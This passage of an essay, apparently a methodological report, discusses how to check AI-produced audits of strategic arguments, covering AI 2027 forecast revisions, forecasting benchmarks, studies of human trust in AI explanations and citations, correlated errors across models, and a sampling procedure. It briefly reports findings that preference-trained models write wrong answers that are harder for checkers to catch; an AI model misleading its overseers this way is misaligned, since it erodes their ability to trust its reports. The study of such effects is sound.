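Defenders replied that the model was never the main basis for the authors' beliefs. One compared it to a rough calculation to check that an idea isn't crazy. Another team member gave a more mixed account. The team first chose 2027 because of one author's forecast, which drew on arguments about training AI agents and a crude early model. Later modelling helped move that author's median to 2028, but the team kept 2027 because it was still the author's most likely year. They would have rewritten the scenario if the model had made 2027 look implausible.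 Other supplements mattered more, such as the forecast of computing power, which went directly into the story.

This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks a broken curve refutes the authors' beliefs. It defends the published case less well, because readers who took the 2027 date from the model had less evidence for it than they thought. An audit can check whether the published evidence supports a conclusion, but only the authors can say which parts of that evidence would change their minds.

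### Grades that went out of date

By July, new data had raised the authors' February grade from about 65% of the scenario's pace to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can take over a company's programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

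Lifland and colleagues changed their minds sharply in November. They now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They estimate that AI's contribution to the speed of research is five months ahead of AI 2027. Under even the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4%.

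The main new evidence was an 11-week METR study of Anthropic, which 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes in detail. A combined benchmark score for Anthropic's internal models had been rising by about 15 points a year. From October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed. Multiplying the extra 0.9 by 80% gives 0.72, hence the estimate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7.

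That figure is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the overall speed-up runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of estimating how hard the questions are gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, the same calculation would attribute a speed-up of only 8% to AI. METR also concluded that changes in the growth of computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version, so an outside auditor should mark that conclusion as impossible to check. Lifland's team published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

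The February grade came from comparing a range of 2025 figures with the scenario, whereas the November estimate is about how much AI now speeds up research, so the estimate doesn't show that the grade was wrong. But someone who had read only the February grade would have believed in November that reality was running well behind AI 2027. The June scorecard's "open" label for general AI by 2027 has lasted better because it committed its author to less. The evidence listed beside it, that nobody had shown AI doing research from start to finish, needs rechecking.

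### Forecasting against known outcomes

AI systems do much better when a question has an outcome that will settle it. In ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. Epoch AI explains that this means they can't have memorised the answers. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the rest come from databases of figures such as share prices. The test compares AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records.

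In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, in an earlier round. By July 2026, several systems had probably caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives a p-value of 0.41 for the difference between the superforecasters and the top system, from Cassi AI. A p-value that high means the data don't show a reliable difference between the two, but it doesn't establish that they are equally good.

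The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the comparison with current systems relies on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone, without the discussion and updating that normally improve their forecasts. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services. But a more recent comparison gave a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a negligible margin. Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

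Much of the skill on market questions comes from other people's forecasts. ForecastBench gives entrants a market price from ten days before their answer is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that copying this price would score 70.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. As of 11 August, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system (76.6) and the superforecasters (75.6) came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools that outside entrants can use, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

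Prediction markets seldom cover the premises of a strategic argument, and no future event will settle whether security deserves a lower priority. A forecast can be right even when the argument for it is bad. If an AI able to replace the best researchers arrives in 2027, AI 2027 will have been right about the year, even though its timelines model barely depended on how capable AI was at the start. The prediction would score well on a forecasting test, but an audit of the argument should still report that fault.

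Strategic arguments also consist largely of conditional and causal claims, which are harder for AI forecasters. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of an election. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then persist, so "if they win, the economy will probably be bad" can be true even if their victory does no harm. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study causal forecasts, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a government's AI policy.

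AI progress is hard to forecast. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters this summer gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2026. Todd counts one as solved in September. An auditor who asks a forecasting system about an essay's predictions about AI should therefore expect its answers to underestimate the pace of progress.

Even so, a forecasting system could replace a vague "on track" with a probability. For the argument about model weights, it could estimate the chance that open models will still be within six months of the best closed ones at the end of 2027. That would help with step 2, but the argument would still need evidence for steps 3 to 5.

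## How to check an audit before relying on it

An audit helps only if its reader can tell the good verdicts from the bad ones. Most audits offer an explanation, a confidence figure and some links for this purpose. In experiments, all three changed how much people trusted an answer, but reading the source text did more to help them catch errors.

### Explanations and evidence

In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (April 2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues tested whether a model's explanation helps people judge its answer. They showed 19 undergraduates answers to competition mathematics problems, half with the model's working and half without. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the working and 80.9% with it. The gap is about four judgements out of 152, too small to show that explanations do harm, but there was no sign that they helped.

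For larger tests, the team replaced the students with three small language models, whose judgements agreed moderately with the students' (a kappa of about 0.5). The team scored each set of explanations by how often it led a judge to the right verdict, with equal weight on right and wrong answers, so accepting every answer would score 0.5. Across seven models and five benchmarks, the more accurate models tended to write explanations that scored lower, mostly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Training can also make wrong answers harder to catch. With explanations from one small model, judges caught 72% of the wrong answers that had fooled them at first, but only 60% after the model was trained on preferences between answers.

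Making the explanations sound less certain helped little. Zhu and colleagues ranked each model's answers by its internal confidence and reworded the explanations for the lowest-ranked answers to express doubt, varying the share reworded from none to all. The best share was usually none or all, and the gain was typically below 0.02, because the models' internal confidence often didn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. If it had, rewording only the explanations for wrong answers would have worked best.

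Scores on factual questions rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model provided outside information by checking each statement in an explanation and marking the faulty ones. This is encouraging for evidence audits, which do much the same thing, although the judges in that test were language models.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI explanations with source text as aids for checking AI output. Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 162 members of the public to check details that an AI had extracted from three science articles. About 30% of the details were deliberately wrong. Each participant saw the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or an AI's explanation. The last two columns below are derived from the paper's reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

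| What people saw | Time per answer | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | about 26% | about 9% |
| three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | about 19% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | about 60% | about 2% |

Overall accuracy barely differed, but people who saw explanations accepted most of the errors. The test put explanations at a disadvantage, because the researchers told the AI to justify each answer but told participants that it would check the answer. Still, a checker that reaches a wrong verdict will usually write a one-sided explanation too.

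*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested a task closer to an audit. Crowd workers checked sentences written by Gemini, with various kinds of help from an AI checker that searches the web. The most useful comparison covers the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident. Showing people only the checker's search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 79% when its hidden verdict was right, and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the verdict and reasoning helped more when the checker was right, but made people less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong.

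In a later round, after the workers had more practice, seeing the evidence alone no longer helped them, and seeing everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An experienced researcher therefore has good reason to read the sources before the verdict.

Rechecking only the verdicts with low confidence can work, but it depends on the checker's confidence being well calibrated. Jain and colleagues had such a checker. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and handing the 280 least confident verdicts to people who could see the evidence raised the total to 91.3%. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar division of labour with GPT-5-mini on a wider range of questions, including long documents and the detection of deception. Adding people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. GPT-5-mini's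 confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong, and people were right and GPT-5-mini wrong on only 8.9% of questions.

### What links do to trust

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a randomised experiment with 4,927 people in the United States. Participants read AI search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how much they trusted them. Adding reference links raised trust just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also found that citations make people trust an answer more.

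Colour-coding passages by the AI's confidence lowered trust. Li and Aral conclude that this happens whether the confidence is high or low, but no group saw only high-confidence highlighting. One group had only low-confidence passages highlighted, in orange, and another also had high-confidence passages highlighted in green. Trust fell in both groups, but more in the orange-only group. The result therefore doesn't show that a high confidence figure in an audit makes readers more suspicious.

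People seem to check AI output less than they say they do. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and about 75% of those who answered the question said they checked at least some of the time. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) recorded what users did, and found that they clicked on or hovered over fewer than a quarter of references on every system. On ChatGPT, where they did so most, they clicked on about 12%. The two results can both be true, since someone who opens one link in ten does check some of the time.

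In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 13 of 75 authors who used AI said they had cited its suggested papers without reading them. These samples are small, but they give no reason to assume that someone else has already opened the links in an audit.

### Asking a second model

The easiest check is to give the audit to another model, as Harris did when Gemini reviewed Claude's work on *Situational Awareness*. This is less useful if the two models make the same mistakes.

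Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the 33% expected if they had picked at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably show some overlap too. More worryingly, accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies.

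Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula given earlier for news reports that share a source, nine such judges are worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, though nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be unanimous and wrong. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which those people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. But the best single model also matched or beat the whole panel on all three datasets tested.

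Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both accept. If they miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of false claims, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, that share is

$$m_1m_2+\rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

The checker in the earlier examples misses 20% of false claims. If a second, equally good checker made independent errors, both would miss only 4%. Gorbett and colleagues measured average error correlations of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both checkers would miss about 10% and 8% of false claims, respectively. The second model therefore catches at least half of what the first one missed, and choosing it from another company adds little. Adding a second checker also increases false alarms. If each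 checker wrongly flags 10% of sound claims, and a flag from either one counts, together they will wrongly flag between 10% and 19% of them.

The correlations come from simple classifiers that Gorbett and colleagues trained on the internal activity of open models, so the figures for written verdicts may differ. Shared misses changed just as little. Pairing models from different families lowered them from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of classifier and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

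Gorbett and colleagues also describe a test that needs no answer key. A reader asks both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite, worded so that exactly one must be true. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, so a clean result is only weak evidence that they share no errors.

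In the most direct test, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors and compared several kinds of review. The best second model reached an F1 of 32.3%, compared with 27.1% for a model reviewing its own work and 24.0% for a lighter second model. All of these scores are low, and a carelessly chosen second model could cancel the benefit of using one.

Rerunning the same model is a weak check too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) asked GPT-4.1 difficult science questions 50 times each. On questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

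Agreement between models is better evidence that a reference exists than that a claim is true. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found that 95.6% of the works cited by three or more models were accurate. Models probably invent different fake titles, so they seldom agree on one. They are more likely to repeat the same common misconception or widely copied press release. Agreement is also risky to rely on for matters of interpretation. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that diagnosed students' mistakes in tutoring dialogues agreed with one another (kappa 0.76 to 0.78) much more than with human judges (0.52 to 0.60).

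### Fixed rules or model judges

Since models share errors, some people would give as much of the checking as possible to ordinary software with fixed rules. Such software can check yes-or-no questions, such as whether a link works, whether a quotation appears in the source, and whether a date falls within a given period. It produces the same result every time, and when it fails, anyone can find the rule responsible, so using a language model for these checks adds uncertainty for no benefit.

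One advocate of this view tried it in a simulation. Each citation started with 100 points and lost some for its age, a suspicious web domain, or wording typical of conspiracy theories. The program accepted every genuine citation, so its rejections were always right. But in a run with about 48 genuine citations and 52 fabricated ones, it rejected 19 of the fabricated ones, and the other 33 made up about 41% of the citations it accepted.

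The advocate sensibly concluded that such rules have high precision and low coverage. But these rules mostly scored how respectable a source looked, so we can't infer much from the simulation about exact tests, such as searching a page for a quotation. Exact tests can also miss errors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated references in papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, and a common fault was a working link to an unrelated paper. Software has to confirm that the title, authors and link all belong to the same source, and even then it hasn't checked whether the source supports the claim.

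*AI for AI for Epistemics*, by the research organisation Forethought, argues for more ambitious tools. It argues that current models are already good enough for many useful aids to reasoning, and that the main shortage is of people to build them. Once AI does more of the building, anyone with enough computing power could make strong tools quickly. Waiting has a downside, because people may need better judgement before the most consequential decisions about AI, and fixed rules can't weigh a causal argument.

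Forethought also warns that where nobody can check the answers, developers may end up with a tool that satisfies its users without leading them to the truth. A mediocre tool that people trust early on may also be hard to displace. Forethought therefore wants open tools whose workings outsiders can inspect.

The two positions overlap a good deal. The advocate of rules would leave interpretation to models and experts, and both sides want a record that others can examine. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a tool that combines the two approaches. The tool looks up each reference before a model judges the match, sends only suspicious cases to a second model, and keeps the first verdict on record if the second model overrules it.

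People still disagree about how far to trust a model's judgement when there is no known answer to compare it with. An AI verdict on a premise such as "a lead of a few months is worth little" should count as one more opinion.

### The procedure

These results suggest a way to check an audit in days rather than months. Steps 1 and 5 have to come before the audit runs.

1. List the decisive claims before seeing any verdicts. Otherwise the audit's own list will determine what seems important, and a premise that it left out will stay out. Include premises that the author never states, like most of those in the argument about model weights.

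2. Open every source behind the decisive claims and find the supporting passage. Decide what the passage shows before reading the audit's explanation, since explanations lead people to accept errors. Copy the passage into the record, and follow any repeated figure back to its origin.

3. Search separately for contrary evidence. Use a fresh session without the audit's notes and ask for the best case against each decisive claim. Reading the cited sources carefully can't reveal a source that the audit never found. Record the queries too, so that readers can tell a search that found nothing from a search that nobody ran.

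4. Check a random sample of the remaining claims. Let software pick them, because a person choosing by eye will tend to pick the interesting ones or the easy ones. Sample from all the verdicts, including those with high confidence, because a checker's confidence may not track its errors.

5. Plant test claims. Most claims in a good report are sound, so a random sample contains too few false ones to show how many the audit misses. Alter sound sentences in a copy of the report, using the kinds of mistake that DeepFact's team planted, such as dropped qualifiers. Keep the list of changes where the checker can't see it.

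6. Date each verdict, and give the date of the evidence as well. Aschenbrenner's revenue prediction went from a clear miss to nearly on time within months, at least on one reading. A claim about what AI can do also needs the name of the model tested.

7. Publish the prompts, the model and its settings, every change to a verdict, and later corrections. Others can then repeat the audit, and can see whether its author kept rewording a prompt until the answer suited them. Leave the old verdict visible beside the new one.

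### An audit of 240 claims

Suppose a strategy report makes 240 claims, and a researcher lists 12 of them as decisive. The researcher adds 20 false statements to a copy of the report and runs the audit on all 260 statements. The researcher then checks the audit's verdicts on all 12 decisive claims and a random 60 of the other 228, and counts how many are wrong.

Because the researcher checks every decisive claim, there is no sampling error for those 12, though a person can still misread a source. For the other 228, suppose the sample turns up no errors. If a share $e$ of the verdicts were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 right ones would be about $(1-e)^{60}$. Setting this to 5% gives

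$$e=1-0.05^{1/60}\approx 4.9\%.$$

If a check of 60 verdicts finds no errors, the audit's error rate could still be about 5%. This figure is a quick approximation, three divided by the sample size, and it assumes a very large pool of claims. An exact calculation for 228 claims gives a slightly lower rate, but it still allows for nine wrong verdicts among the 168 that nobody checked.

| Result | Best estimate | 95% range |
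|---|---|---|
| no errors in 60 verdicts | 0% wrong | 0% to about 5% |
| three errors in 60 verdicts | 5% wrong | about 1% to 14% |
| 14 of 20 planted errors caught | 70% detection | about 46% to 88% |

The first range uses a one-sided limit, and the other two use the standard Clopper–Pearson method. With three errors in the sample, the 228 claims could contain only those three errors or as many as about 30. The researcher should look at what the three have in common. If all three rest on outdated figures, for example, it makes sense to recheck every verdict that depends on a recent number.

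A detection rate between 46% and 88% on the planted errors means that the audit is likely to miss between 12% and 54% of false claims. If 12 of the report's own claims are false, the audit would probably pass between one and seven of them. The random sample couldn't have measured that rate, because it would probably have included only about three of the 12.

Even if the audit had caught all 20 planted errors, its true detection rate could be as low as 83%. Planting 80 errors and catching 56 would narrow the range to about 59–80%, but it would take several more hours. These ranges also assume that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A changed date is usually easier to catch than a conclusion that goes slightly too far, so the results should list misses by type. If all six misses were overstated conclusions, a 70% detection rate would greatly overstate how well the audit works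 on a strategy essay.

An audit that is poor at detecting false claims can also produce a clean sample if the report contained few of them. The same audit could do badly on a report with more false claims.

### How long it takes

There seem to be no published timings for the whole procedure. The crowd workers in the DeepMind study checked about 25 ordinary sentences an hour, or about 14 harder ones. DeepFact's experts averaged about 25 minutes a claim, including repeat rounds. The range below for the 60 sampled claims is based on the crowd workers' slower pace and the experts' average. The other rows are rough guesses.

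| Task | Fewest hours | Most hours |
|---|---|---|
| list the decisive claims | 1 | 2 |
| check 12 decisive claims | 5 | 12 |
| search for contrary evidence | 3 | 6 |
| check 60 other claims | 4 | 25 |
| write and score 20 planted errors | 2 | 4 |
| record and publish | 1 | 2 |
| total | 16 | 51 |

The lower total is optimistic, because the crowd workers were right on only about 70% of the hard sentences. At ten minutes for each sampled claim, the job would take around 30 hours. Checking all 240 claims at the experts' pace would take 100 hours.

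### How much checking is enough

The amount of checking should depend on what the audit is for, since thirty hours is too much for a blog post and very little for a million-dollar grant.

An audit used to find leads needs almost no checking, because a bad lead wastes only a few minutes and the reader will open the source anyway before following it up. The one precaution is not to treat a claim as settled just because the audit passed it.

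Readers should check the source passage behind each background fact they intend to repeat, and give the date of the evidence. Checking fifteen facts might take two or three hours. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) similarly recommends that students verify every reference a model generates. For tools that extract information directly from indexed papers, it accepts a check of 25% of the items, spread across different kinds. A fixed percentage is a poor rule because the strength of a sample depends mainly on how many items it contains. In an audit of 40 claims, a 25% check covers ten, and finding no errors in those ten still allows an error rate as high as about 26%.

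Claims that guide funding or strategy need the full procedure, and a second person should check the decisive ones without seeing the first person's answers. When Jain and colleagues gave several people the same hard sentences and evidence, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time. Two people can't form a useful majority, but their disagreements show which claims need more work.

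The funder should set the pass mark before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever score the audit got. A reasonable mark for a large grant might be no failed decisive claims, at most one error in the sample of 60, and at least 18 of the 20 planted errors caught. The audit in the example caught 14, so it would fail. Its flags would still be worth following up, but the funder would have to check by hand any other claim that matters.
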